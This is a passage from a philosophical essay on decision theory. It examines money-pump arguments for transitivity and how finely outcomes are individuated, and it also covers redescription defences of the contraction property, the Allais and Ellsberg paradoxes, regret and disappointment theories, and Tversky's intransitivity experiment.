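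If we kept the internal limit but added a rule against caring about the pairing itself, we would exclude Herb, but also the guest who won't take the larger piece of fruit if that leaves only a smaller one for her host. Making an exception for her because politeness is worth caring about would return us to Broome's limit. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz criticises a similar restriction in economics, which allows people to prefer an apple to a banana but forbids them to care what is left for someone else or what other objects are available. He says that it often misrepresents what people value, though he knows of no good solution to the problem it was meant to solve.

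## Money pumps once outcomes are finely described

The money pump's apparent explanation of what is wrong with the academic's cycle depends on a given list of outcomes. The dean's offers cost the academic money because she treats A⁻, the full professorship minus $20, as the same outcome however she got it. If she doesn't, she may be able to keep both her cyclic preferences and her money.

### Refusing the dean's first offer

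In the upfront pump, she pays $20 at the first offer because refusing would leave her with the associate professorship (B), and she prefers A⁻ to B. Let A* be the full professorship minus $20 when she could have kept it for free. She might prefer A⁻ to B but B to A*, because she is happy to pay $20 for a better job but would find it humiliating to pay $20 for nothing. If so, she refuses the dean's first offer, which would get her A*, then takes B at the second offer and pays nothing. Gustafsson attributes this escape to Frederic Schick, who published it in 1986.

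She ends up with B, although she started with A and prefers A to B. But the dean has only swapped one job for another and made no money from her, so this isn't a money pump.

Unlike Maurice's finer description, the academic's split between A⁻ and A* doesn't remove the cycle, because her preferences among the three jobs are still A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. She still violates transitivity, but the pump no longer shows that anything is wrong with that. If she minds enough about paying for what she could have kept, no money pump will work on her, because every money pump gets people to do that.

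### Gustafsson's principle

Gustafsson answers that if we could individuate outcomes without restriction, any sequence of choices would be compatible with rationality. He therefore adopts the Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference, under which two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them.

This is close to Broome's limit, which counts two outcomes as different if and only if rationality permits a preference between them. The two principles disagree only about outcomes that a rational person could neither rank nor be indifferent between. Suppose that life as a nun and life as a racing driver were so unlike that rationality forbade any comparison of them, even as equally good. Broome's limit would count them as the same outcome, which is absurd, but Gustafsson's principle would count them as different. (Gustafsson also argues that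 rational preferences are complete. If he is right, there are no such pairs, and the two principles agree.)

The principle may seem to count different outcomes as the same. Suppose that rationality requires the coffee drinker to be indifferent between cups that taste the same to her. Then the cups with one and two lumps of sugar are the same outcome, and so are the cups with two and three, which makes all three the same outcome. But it is surely rational for her to prefer three lumps to one, since she can taste the difference. Gustafsson replies that we can tell one lump from two indirectly, because one lump tastes different from three, while two lumps taste the same as three. This seems right, because the difference is in the cup itself and the third cup only helps us detect it.

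The principle blocks the academic's escape only if it counts A⁻ and A* as one outcome. So Gustafsson has to show that it is irrational for her to care, for its own sake, whether she could have kept A.

### Is it irrational to mind paying for nothing?

Gustafsson argues for this when discussing agents who avoid exploitation by caring about how they reach an outcome. Suppose the academic resolves at the start to refuse every offer. At the third offer she still prefers C to A, but she might rather keep A and follow her plan than take C and break it. Gustafsson asks why she would still care about the plan, since her reasons for adopting it no longer apply and having made a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it.

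Or she might hate paying for what she could have kept. In the standard pump, where the payment comes last, she has already given up A by the time the dean offers her A⁻ in exchange for B. Her chance to keep A for free is then a sunk cost, and Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to let it affect her choice. Robert Nozick has argued that we should not always ignore sunk costs, but ignoring this one seems sensible.

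The upfront pump is harder for Gustafsson, because she still holds A when she decides whether to pay, so nothing is sunk yet. His answer runs roughly as follows:

1. Once she has refused the first offer, she can no longer pay for nothing, so her dislike of doing so can't affect her later choices.
2. She would therefore take C at the third offer and, foreseeing that, B at the second.
3. So she knows from the start that she won't keep A, whatever she does about the first offer.
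4. She should therefore treat A as a cost that will be sunk, and it is irrational to mind losing it.

The last step is the weakest. The dean exploits her only if she could have kept A for free, so Gustafsson must claim both that she could have kept it and that she should choose as if she couldn't. These claims are compatible, because she can refuse all three offers but knows she won't. But it isn't obvious that she should stop minding that she could have kept A for free. Someone who never cancels a subscription may be irrational for not cancelling, but it doesn't seem irrational for him to hate paying for it, even if he knows he will never cancel.

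Gustafsson accepts that this is a substantial restriction on what people may prefer, and that a purely formal decision theory would not include it. A Humean has to reject the restriction because it rules out a preference on the basis of its content.

### Leading Maurice in a circle

Maurice seems to have the opposite problem. His preferences over the finer outcomes are transitive, but Filipović argues that a trader can still take his money. Recall that his ranking is H_R ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H_M, where H_R is staying home having turned down Rome and H_M is staying home having turned down mountaineering. Suppose he has a place on a mountaineering trip, and the trader charges $20 for each swap:

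| Offer | If he refuses, he has | If he pays, he has |
|---|---|---|
| Rome instead of mountaineering | M | R |
| Home instead of Rome | R | H_R |
| Mountaineering instead of home | H_M | M |

Each time, Maurice prefers what he gets by paying. After three trades he is going mountaineering again and has lost $60.

The invented desirabilities from earlier (10 for H_R, 7 for R, 4 for M and 2 for H_M) show where the loss occurs. Ignoring the money, he gains 3 from the first trade, 3 from the second and 2 from the third. Since he ends up where he started, he must also have lost 8. He lost it between the second and third trades, when the offer of mountaineering turned his evening at home from H_R into H_M without his agreement.

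Broome uses this to defend Maurice. In the passage Filipović quotes, Broome compares the trader to someone who steals Maurice's shirt and makes him buy it back. Being rational wouldn't protect Maurice from a trick like that, so his losses aren't evidence that he is irrational.

Filipović replies that the trader has no unfair advantage, such as knowledge that Maurice lacks. Theorists often use this test to decide whether a pump is fair. Rabinowicz (2006), in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments*, describes the exploiter in such arguments as a bookie who "doesn't know more than the agent himself". Filipović adds that if money pumps are to have any practical significance, respecting the axioms ought to prevent this sort of trading.

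His reply doesn't quite answer Broome's point, since a thief needn't know more than his victim. But Broome's comparison is a little unfair to the trader, who has only offered Maurice a holiday, and most people lose nothing by such an offer.

It matters more whether Maurice knows about the third offer in advance. If he doesn't, the trader does know something he doesn't. If he instead knows the whole series and that it ends at his first refusal, he can see that he would pay to go mountaineering at the third offer. Accepting the second would therefore leave him with the mountains and $60 poorer, while refusing it would leave him with Rome and $20 poorer. So he refuses the second offer, having paid $20 for a holiday he prefers to the original one. To get him to accept all three offers, the trader has to keep the third secret or rely on Maurice not thinking ahead.

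This result is general. Suppose that each possible end of a series is one definite outcome, that chance plays no part, and that Maurice has a complete and transitive ranking of those outcomes. If he plans backwards from the last choice, he will reach an end he ranks at least as high as every other. So he will never pay for an outcome he could have had for free.

### Paying to avoid an offer

The upfront pump gives a stranger result. Suppose Maurice is planning to stay at home and knows which offers are coming. First, he can pay $20 to stay at home. If he refuses, the trader will offer him Rome for free, and if he refuses that, mountaineering for free. Accepting any offer ends the series. Let H_R⁻ be H_R minus $20, and assume he still prefers H_R⁻ to Rome.

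| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses, he ends up with | He takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: mountaineering | M | H_M | M |
| Second: Rome | R | M | R |
| First: pay $20 and hear no more | H_R⁻ | R | H_R⁻ |

Maurice knows everything the trader knows, and he pays $20 to stay at home when he could have stayed at home for free. On the coarse description, the trader has exploited him. On Maurice's own description, refusing every offer would have got him H_M, an evening as a coward, and he has paid for an evening without cowardice. This isn't so odd, since people cross the road to avoid a charity collector they would be ashamed to refuse, and some would presumably pay a little to do so.

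Maurice might think that dodging the offer of mountaineering is as cowardly as refusing it. Then paying would get him only H_M minus $20, so he would go to Rome for free instead. Either way, he doesn't pay for anything he thinks he could have had for free.

Filipović is right that people with transitive preferences over fine outcomes can still pay for coarse goods they already have. But that is evidence of irrationality only if the coarse goods are the right outcomes, and Maurice denies that they are.

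### Do pumps need tradable goods?

Filipović argues more broadly that money pumps work by exchanging commodities, so they can't work on outcomes that nobody can exchange. A trader can sell Maurice a trip to Rome, but not "staying home having turned down Rome" as an alternative to mountaineering. Filipović concludes that money pumps presuppose a coarse description of outcomes, and that under this description there are convincing counterexamples to transitivity, including Maurice's preferences.

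Gustafsson recognises a version of this problem. His argument assumes that an agent with the offending preferences could face the pump, which he admits is a substantial assumption. The Maurice who would prefer mountaineering even to H_R still has cyclic preferences, but it seems that he could not face the pump, because nobody could offer him a choice between M and H_R.

Gustafsson uses his principle to avoid this problem. H_R and H_M differ both in what Maurice turned down and in whether he is a coward, and Gustafsson thinks Maurice may rationally care only about the second difference. H_R is therefore the same outcome as staying home without being a coward, and that outcome could be available alongside mountaineering. Maurice might have climbed the same mountain last week, for example, in which case staying home today would not make him a coward. The pump is then possible, and it works against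 this Maurice.

The goods need not be things that people buy and sell, either, though those are the easiest examples. Gustafsson also considers a cycle of preferences among populations that differ in size and in how good people's lives are. He asks whether the pump would be impossible if each person had to come into existence through the causal history that in fact produced them, and he rejects that view of what is essential to a person. He doesn't see it as a problem that nobody can trade populations, since the pump only needs outcomes that a single series of choices could lead to.

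Filipović's claim about commodities is therefore too strong. But he is right that the argument needs an account of which outcomes are the same, and on Gustafsson's view the principle provides one.

### What the pump can support

To count the academic as irrational and Maurice as rational, we have to treat A⁻ and A* as one outcome and H_R and H_M as two. The money pump can't justify this, because we can't know whether someone has paid for what she could have kept for free until we know which outcomes are the same. So the pump presupposes a limit on how finely we distinguish outcomes, and that limit determines who has cyclic preferences.

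The pump still adds something, because someone could accept everything Broome says about which outcomes are different and yet see nothing wrong with cyclic preferences among them. The pump gives her a reason to think something is wrong with such preferences. But this support for transitivity takes the list of outcomes as given, so it can't justify the list.

Some Humeans follow Mamou in assuming that a description already includes everything relevant to the agent. Filipović (2023) argues in *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments* that they must either accept Broome's conclusions or lose the money pump as an effective justification of the axioms.

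This seems too pessimistic, because a Humean can often rely on what the agent cares about. If the academic doesn't mind whether she could have kept A, then A⁻ and A* are the same to her, and the pump works by her own standards. Minding a little wouldn't help her either, because the dean could ask for one cent instead of $20. She would then escape only if she preferred a job with lower standing to paying a cent for nothing. Few people mind that much, but a Humean can't use the pump to criticize those who do, even though their preferences among the three jobs are still cyclic.

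### Does only the outcome matter?

A more general dispute lies behind this one. A decision tree is a diagram of the choices an agent may face and where each leads. The economist Peter Hammond proposed that only outcomes should matter in such a tree. As Gustafsson states the rule, an agent follows a plan if and only if she would choose its result in a single choice among the results of all the plans open to her. The rule applies again at each later point, so neither the order of the choices nor the branches she has left behind make a difference.

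The rule implies the contraction property. Suppose she picks x from {x, y, z}. In a tree where she first decides whether to take z and, if she doesn't, chooses between x and y, the rule allows her to pass up z and then take x. The rule also applies to the choice between x and y, so x must be something she would pick from {x, y}. The academic's choices violate the contraction property, so she can't follow Hammond's rule in every tree.

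Gustafsson's argument uses weaker assumptions. He assumes that the branches an agent has left behind don't affect which of her remaining options are rational, and that she is irrational if she knowingly pays an exploiter for what she could have kept for free.

An agent who rejects the assumption about past branches can escape the pump without redescribing anything. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, considers a rule that excludes an option if some other option is preferred both to it and to everything it is preferred to. When A is available, the rule excludes A⁻. If the academic applies the rule to the whole series of offers, she must not end up with A⁻, even if she has to go against her preference at one offer to avoid it. Rabinowicz similarly holds that a logically competent agent is open to exploitation only if she decides issues one by one instead of together.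 He adds that deciding them together can be costly and inconvenient, especially when the opportunities are spread over time.

Mark Machina also thinks that past branches can matter. In an example that Gustafsson discusses, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either one outright. The coin comes up heads, so Abigail wins. The mother now prefers to give Abigail the treat, and this seems rational. But if only the coarse outcomes that are still possible mattered, she would be indifferent again. She would also prefer another toss to giving either child the treat, so she would keep tossing the coin for as long as she could.

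Machina concludes that the mother may take into account a part of the decision tree that is no longer open to her. Gustafsson replies that Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly. The mother cares about fairness, so her preference after the coin toss concerns the outcomes still open to her, and she doesn't need to consider the part of the tree that is closed.

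This reply is plausible, but it makes his case against the academic harder to make. Whether Abigail gets the treat fairly depends on how the coin landed, which is as much a fact about the past as whether the academic could have kept A. So Gustafsson can't object to A* merely because its description refers to the past. He has to say that fairness is worth caring about and that having paid for nothing isn't, at least for its own sake.

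If we may put *any* fact about the past into the outcome, Hammond's rule no longer rules out any pattern of choice. Suppose we take an agent, whatever she would choose at each point in a tree, and describe each end of the tree by the whole route to it. We then count the choices on that route that differ from what she would do, and rank the ends so that fewer is better. From any point in the tree, choosing as she would adds nothing to the count, while every other route adds at least one. So she always reaches the best end still open to her, and therefore satisfies the rule. On this ranking, the academic who pays the dean $20 at the first offer likes that end best and keeping A for free least.

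In 2001 the philosopher Bruno Verbeek asked which descriptions of outcomes keep a rule like Hammond's from being trivial. One natural requirement is that the same outcome can occur in more than one tree, because otherwise we can't infer from an agent's choices in one tree what she should do in another. A description that includes the whole route fails this test. "Abigail gets the treat fairly" passes, since the mother could also have drawn straws. But "paying for what I could have kept" passes too, because it can happen with jobs, holidays or shares. To stop the academic from using that description, we would still need either Gustafsson's claim that it is irrational to care about such payments or evidence that she doesn't care about them.

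## The same strategy applied to other axioms

Broome, Dreier and Pettit set limits on when someone may count one outcome as two. Baccelli and Mongin think it is wrong to check redescriptions against these limits, because doing so takes each redescription as it stands, and most are only sketches. They would rather use decision theorists' existing tools to develop a redescription into a full theory, and then see whether it still protects the axiom. They try this on the contraction property and on two famous objections to expected utility theory.

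They have three complaints about the usual redescriptions. A redescription is often *incomplete*, because it adds a feeling such as regret to one outcome but not to others where the agent would feel it too. It usually saves the axiom only vacuously. It is also *insular*, because it ignores existing theories about the same feeling or norm. They compare the vacuous defence to a scientist dismissing a failed experiment by saying that it didn't meet the conditions for a proper test, which may be true but doesn't explain the result. They think insularity matters most, since a proper theory might fix the other two faults as well.

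### Manners and invitations in a formal theory

Sen's guest is offered pieces of cake x, y and z, listed from smallest to largest, and takes y, but takes x when offered only x and y. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, can account for this without counting the same piece of cake as two different options. They represent a norm as a list of pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option that the norm forbids picking from it. The agent picks an option if the norm permits it and she weakly prefers it to everything else the norm permits.

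If the norm forbids taking the largest piece, it permits only x from {x, y}, but both x and y from {x, y, z}. A guest who follows the norm but prefers larger pieces, ranking them z ≻ y ≻ x, will therefore take x from the first menu and y from the second.

Baccelli and Mongin restate the contraction property to fit this model. Suppose the options the norm permits in one menu include all those it permits in a second. If the guest picks y from the first menu, she must also pick it from the second, provided the norm permits y there. But the norm forbids taking y from {x, y}, so the restated property places no constraint on her choice and holds only vacuously, even though the model is neither insular nor incomplete.

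That is true of these two menus, but the restated property constrains her choices from others. Suppose there is a fourth piece, w, which is smaller than x. If she takes y from {w, x, y, z}, she must also take y from {x, y, z}, because the norm permits it both times. She couldn't justify taking x instead by appealing to manners.

A more serious problem is that Bossert and Suzumura allow any norm that leaves at least one permitted option on each menu. The academic with the three job offers could claim to follow a norm that forbids everything except what she picks. Her choices would then fit the model, and anyone else's could be made to fit in the same way. Bossert and Suzumura say they aren't recommending arbitrary norms, but we still need some way to tell which norms an agent really follows.

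Sen's tea example needs a different model, because there the menu gives the guest information. Bossert (2001), in *Choices, consequences, and rationality*, treats an option as a set of possible outcomes, without assigning them probabilities. When her acquaintance offers only tea, accepting could lead to tea in a house without cocaine or tea in a house with it. When he offers cocaine too, only the second is possible. Suppose her ranking is

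tea in a house without cocaine ≻ not going ≻ tea in a house with cocaine ≻ taking cocaine

and that she would rather risk the unknown house than not go. She accepts the first invitation and declines the second.

Baccelli and Mongin admire this model but point out that the uncertain option is missing from the second menu, so the contraction property again holds vacuously. It is hard to see why that is a defect here. A consistency condition shouldn't require the guest to ignore something she has learned that matters to her. Her ranking explains why she declines, even though the contraction property doesn't.

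### When the menu makes an option wrong

Moral beliefs pose a problem for a related axiom, the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. It requires, roughly, that adding or removing options the agent doesn't pick shouldn't change what she picks. For someone who always picks exactly one option, it is equivalent to the contraction property.

Suppose a landlord has an unheated room and knows someone with nowhere to sleep. If she can't heat the room, she lets it cheaply, because a cold room is better than the street. If she could install a heater, she thinks it would be wrong to let the room cold, but she doesn't want to pay for one, so she leaves the room empty. She picks "let it cold" from the smaller menu and "leave it empty" from the larger one, although "let it cold" is on both. Moral philosophers have discussed several cases with this structure.

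We could split the option into letting the room cold permissibly and letting it cold wrongly. This protects the axiom but makes it harder to predict her choice from one menu using her choice from the other. The split also makes some of her preferences harder to test than Maurice's. He can stay at home without being a coward even when mountaineering is available, for instance if he climbed the same mountain last week. If the landlord thinks that letting a room cold is always wrong when she could heat it, she allows no such exception.

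Bossert and Suzumura's model seems to describe her better. In it, letting the place cold is the same option both times, but a norm forbids it when she could install a heater. She ranks "let it cold" over "leave it empty" over "heat it and let it", and picks the highest-ranked option she thinks is allowed.

### The Allais choices

Savage's *sure-thing principle* concerns options whose outcomes depend on chance. According to the principle, if two options have the same outcome when some event occurs, an agent's preference between them doesn't depend on what that shared outcome is.

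The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known counterexample in 1952. Mongin, in *The Allais paradox*, emphasises that Allais was making a claim about how a rational person may choose, although most later economists treated the example as evidence about how people do choose. In the version that philosophers usually discuss, someone draws one of 100 numbered balls from an urn, and the prizes are in millions of francs:

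| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Q₁ | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| P₂ | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Q₂ | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought that a prudent person could prefer P₁ to Q₁ and Q₂ to P₂. P₁ makes her rich for certain, so she may refuse to take any chance of getting nothing. With P₂ and Q₂ she will probably get nothing anyway, so she may as well try for the larger prize. He also argued that a 1% chance of getting nothing matters more on its own than when it is added to an 89% chance.

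The two pairs differ only in the shared prize on balls 12 to 100, so these preferences violate the sure-thing principle. They also conflict with expected utility theory. Preferring P₁ to Q₁ requires

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) + 0.89 u(100)

and subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides leaves 0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0). But preferring Q₂ to P₂ requires exactly the reverse, once we subtract 0.89 u(0) from both sides.

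The usual redescription changes the outcome on ball 11. If she chose Q₁ and drew ball 11, she would regret giving up a certain fortune. If she chose Q₂, she would mind less, since 89 other balls would also have left her with nothing. So her outcome on ball 11 is "nothing, with regret" under Q₁ and "nothing, without regret" under Q₂. The two pairs now differ on ball 11 as well as in the shared prize, so the sure-thing principle does not apply to them.

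Baccelli and Mongin point out that this is incomplete. If she chose P₁ or P₂ and drew one of balls 1 to 10, she would regret missing 500 million. Once we include those regrets, we can't tell what she will choose until we know how to weigh them against each other.

### What theories of regret predict

One simple theory is *minimax regret*. An option's regret on a given ball is the utility of the best prize available on that ball minus the utility of the prize the option gives. The agent chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

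P₁ has a regret of u(500) − u(100) on balls 1 to 10 and none elsewhere. Q₁ has a regret of u(100) − u(0) on ball 11 and none elsewhere. If the utilities of 0, 100 and 500 million are 0, 100 and 180, the largest regrets are 80 for P₁ and 100 for Q₁, so she picks P₁, as Allais wanted.

But her regrets in the second choice are the same as in the first. On balls 12 to 100, P₂ and Q₂ pay the same, so she has nothing to regret, just as when P₁ and Q₁ both paid 100 million. She therefore picks P₂. If the utility of 500 million were above 200, she would pick Q₁ and Q₂ instead. No utilities make her strictly prefer both P₁ to Q₁ and Q₂ to P₂.

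More sophisticated theories, such as one that David Bell published in 1982, average the regrets and also count the prizes. They don't help, because they still compare the options ball by ball, and a ball on which both options pay the same doesn't affect the comparison. They therefore satisfy the sure-thing principle and can't distinguish "nothing, with regret" from "nothing, without regret" in the way the redescription does. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's regret theory can produce the Allais choices, but only if each option has its own separate draw, so that there are no balls on which the two options share an outcome.

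### What a theory of disappointment predicts

An agent feels regret when comparing a prize with what another option would have paid, and disappointment when comparing it with what the same option might have paid, so disappointment can depend on balls 12 to 100. In the simplified version of Bell's 1985 theory that Baccelli and Mongin use, an agent is disappointed when a prize falls short of the option's average payout. The prize is then worth its usual utility minus d(shortfall), where d increases with the shortfall.

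The average payouts are 100 million for P₁, 139 million for Q₁, 11 million for P₂ and 50 million for Q₂. Getting nothing therefore falls 139 million short of the average under Q₁ but only 50 million short under Q₂, which fits the idea that losing is worse when one expected to win.

Baccelli and Mongin say that a very prudent agent, who looks only at the worst value each option could give her, will choose P₁ and Q₂. She does choose P₁, but their claim about Q₂ seems mistaken. The worst value of P₂ is u(0) − d(11), and the worst value of Q₂ is u(0) − d(50), which is lower. So she would choose P₂.

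The theory can still produce the Allais choices if she weighs the values by their probabilities. Suppose the utilities of 0, 100 and 500 million are 0, 100 and 288, and disappointment costs half the shortfall:

| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Q₁ | 288 | −69.5 | 80.5 | 99.75 |
| P₂ | 100 | 100 | −5.5 | 6.1 |
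| Q₂ | 288 | −25 | −25 | 6.3 |

She chooses P₁ and Q₂. With this rule for disappointment, the utility of 500 million has to lie between about 286 and 290.5 to produce these choices. The range is wider if disappointment grows more slowly with the shortfall. If disappointment grows with the square of the shortfall, no utility for 500 million produces them.

However, she now violates the sure-thing principle for sums of money. The 100 million on balls 12 to 100 is worth 100 to her under P₁ but only 80.5 under Q₁, so changing the shared prize can change which option she prefers. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that redescription fails worse here than in Sen's cases. A theory of regret satisfies the principle but does not yield the choices, while a theory of disappointment yields them but violates it.

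### Drawing in two stages

Allais's own options were *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to prizes without mentioning balls. They most directly challenge the *independence* axiom of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theory, which requires an agent who prefers one lottery to another to keep that preference when we mix each with a third lottery in the same proportions. In *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, Mongin and Baccelli (2020) complain that philosophers confuse this axiom with the sure-thing principle, so a defence of one may not defend the other.

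Mongin and Baccelli also use lotteries to argue against the redescription itself. Let L be a lottery that pays 500 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. Q₁ is then equivalent to an 11% chance of L and an 89% chance of 100 million, and Q₂ to an 11% chance of L and an 89% chance of nothing. Suppose the draw has two stages, and the agent gets L at the first stage and nothing at the second. They ask why she should feel bad about this if she chose Q₁ but not if she chose Q₂. In both cases she had L and lost, and the prizes ruled out at the first stage are no longer relevant.

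In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the two-stage and one-stage versions are the same lottery, so someone defending the theory can't say that regret distinguishes the outcomes in one version but not the other.

This argument is good for regret, because once she has L, the alternative she turned down would have paid 100 million in either case, but it is weaker for disappointment. Someone who started with a 99% chance of a fortune may well take losing harder than someone who started with a 10% chance, even if both held L for a while in between. Whether that is reasonable depends on whether she may care about possibilities no longer open to her, which was also the dispute about Machina's mother and her two children.

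### An urn with unknown colours

Baccelli and Mongin find redescription more successful in an example that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn contains one red ball and two others, each black or yellow, but the agent doesn't know how many are black and how many are yellow. She would rather bet $100 on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In each choice, she prefers the bet whose chance of winning she knows.

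These preferences violate the sure-thing principle, since the two choices differ only in what both bets pay on yellow. They also fit no assignment of probabilities, because the first suggests that she thinks red more likely than black, and the second that she thinks "black or yellow" more likely than "red or yellow".

Mongin and Baccelli report that Richard Bradley resolves the conflict by making the chance of winning part of the outcome. Winning $100 on a bet with a one-in-three chance then differs from winning it on a bet with a two-in-three chance, and the sure-thing principle no longer applies. They would find it more natural to add the chance of drawing a ball of the colour that was drawn, which doesn't depend on the bet. But then both bets in each choice again have the same outcome if yellow is drawn, and the violation returns. Bradley's version seems better motivated, because the agent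 plausibly cares how good her chance of winning was and has no obvious reason to care how likely the colour was apart from that.

The solution that Baccelli and Mongin prefer redescribes the possible *states of the world*, which say both what is in the urn and which ball comes out. Number the balls so that ball 1 is red and balls 2 and 3 are the unknown ones, and suppose that each ball is equally likely to come out. The chance of winning each bet is then:

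| Bet | Both black | 2 black, 3 yellow | 2 yellow, 3 black | Both yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

If all four urns are equally likely, red and black have the same average chance of winning, and so do "black or yellow" and "red or yellow". But an agent who dislikes not knowing her chances can use a *second-order* expected utility theory. She works out a bet's expected utility for each urn, applies a function that rises more and more slowly, and then averages the results over the urns. With square roots, for example, red scores 0.58 and black 0.49, while "black or yellow" scores 0.82 and "red or yellow" 0.80. Any other function that rises this way gives the same two preferences.

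Given the agent's attitude to unknown chances, this theory requires Ellsberg's choices rather than just permitting them. The sure-thing principle also holds non-vacuously when we consider uncertainty about the urn and uncertainty about the draw separately, and fails only when we combine them.

But this is an odd success for fine individuation, because the outcomes are still $100 and nothing. The theory also gives up the general form of the sure-thing principle. Baccelli and Mongin accept this because they think anyone who wants to protect an axiom should be prepared to revise it.

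### Changing the utilities instead of the rule

Whether the Allais preferences violate the sure-thing principle depends on whether we count disappointment as part of the outcome. In the weighted-average version, the agent averages u(x) − d(shortfall) over the balls. This average is the expected utility of outcomes such as "100 million when the average was 139 million". If the shortfall is part of the outcome, she maximises expected utility and satisfies the principle. She violates it only if the outcome is just the money and the shortfall affects how she values it.

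Mongin and Baccelli prefer not to redescribe the outcomes. They say it would be "utterly unpractical" to develop a theory of regret or disappointment with outcomes like "100 million with disappointment". One difficulty is that Savage's way of measuring utility relies on constant acts, which give the same outcome whatever happens. No option could always give "100 million when the average was 139 million", because an option certain to give 100 million has an average of 100 million. We would again have to rely on preferences that the agent could never act on.

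Bradley accepts redescription but doesn't conclude that every rational agent must follow expected utility theory as economists state it. According to Mongin and Baccelli, he needs further conditions, which he calls "very demanding", to derive its formulas. They agree with him that the theory is too strict to be a universal requirement of rationality. But they dispute that redescription is a good way to see why, because they think theories that change the expected utility rule show it more clearly.

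Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, thinks the disagreement is largely verbal. Economists want to predict what people will buy, so they define utility over material goods. Philosophers mostly want a general account of how to act on one's goals and beliefs, so they define an agent's utility function over everything she ultimately cares about. On the philosophers' account, Schwarz sees no reason to treat sums of money as the default outcomes and everything else as a *re*description. He mentions that one could treat an outcome as everything that would be the case if the agent did the act.

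Schwarz also rejects Broome's and Gustafsson's limits. Suppose someone prefers x to y although rationality requires indifference, and she pays to get x. Under those limits, her utility function must assign x and y the same utility, so she violates expected utility theory by paying. But she should pay, given what she wants. Schwarz would say that her desire is irrational but that her choice follows correctly from it.

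He accepts that any behaviour then fits the theory. This is a reasonable view of what expected utility theory is for, but it won't satisfy a moderate Humean who hoped to use the axioms to criticise people's choices. She could still criticise people who act against their own goals, but only if she knew what those goals were.

If his aim were to predict behaviour, Schwarz would try to keep the expected utility rule and put constraints on the utility function instead. He credits Richard Pettigrew with showing in 2015 how to recast Buchak's theory of risk in this way. In that theory, an agent may give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. She starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. Let r(p) = p², and let the utilities of 0, 100 and 500 million be 0, 100 and 200. Then Q₁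 is worth

0.99² × 100 + 0.10² × 100 = 99.01

which is less than the 100 that P₁ is worth, while Q₂ is worth 2 and P₂ only 1.21. These are the Allais choices again.

We can turn this into expected utility by accounting for each gamble's risk, subtracting the same amount from the utility of each of its outcomes. Q₁ ordinarily has an expected utility of 109, so subtracting 9.99 from each outcome lowers it to 99.01. We subtract 9.79 for P₂, 18 for Q₂ and nothing for P₁. The agent now maximises expected utility and makes the same choices as before.

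This may not describe her correctly. It implies that 100 million from Q₁ is worth less to her than 100 million from P₁, even after she has won it. That might be true of someone who hates having gambled, but someone else might not care how she got the money and might just have been cautious when choosing. Dreier would ask her which she prefers, but Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this would help in the Allais case. She may say that she would have regretted choosing Q₁, but we still wouldn't know whether regret belongs in her outcomes or somewhere else in her deliberation.

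Constraining the utility function can at least meet the complaint that redescription explains nothing. Suppose disappointment is always proportional to the shortfall, as in the example above. Then an agent may choose P₁ and P₂, Q₁ and Q₂, or P₁ and Q₂, depending on her utilities and how strongly she feels disappointment, but no combination of these would lead her to choose Q₁ and P₂. The theory therefore rules out one of the four patterns, even though it describes outcomes finely enough to allow the Allais choices. That prediction comes entirely from the assumption about disappointment, not from the sure-thing principle.

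## What evidence could show a violation of transitivity

We can fit any pattern of choice to a transitive ranking if we have enough freedom to redescribe outcomes. But if we fix the list of outcomes before we see what the agent does, transitivity still rules out some choices for most lists, so behaviour could reveal intransitive preferences.

Cyclic choices can't show a violation of transitivity if the whole menu counts as part of each outcome. But anyone who describes outcomes this way assumes that any change to the menu could matter to the agent, and that may be false. So experiments on transitivity always test it together with an assumption about what the participants care about. If someone's choices form a cycle, either she has violated transitivity or the assumption is wrong.

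The number of options also matters. If there are three options and we see only one choice from each pair, splitting any one option explains every possible result, so the choices can't count against the split. With five options, a defender of transitivity would have to split at least three to be sure of explaining every possible result.

### Tversky's gambles

The best-known experiment used five options. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, offered people pairs of these gambles:

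| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| G₂ | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| G₃ | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| G₄ | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| G₅ | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore a difference of 1/24 in the chance of winning and take the larger prize, but to notice a difference of 4/24 and take the better odds.

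Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose choices tended toward this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose 20 times between each pair of gambles, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money. Since people don't always choose the same way, Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if someone picked it more than half the time. He then tested *weak stochastic transitivity*, which requires that if someone picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, she also picks x over z at least half the time.

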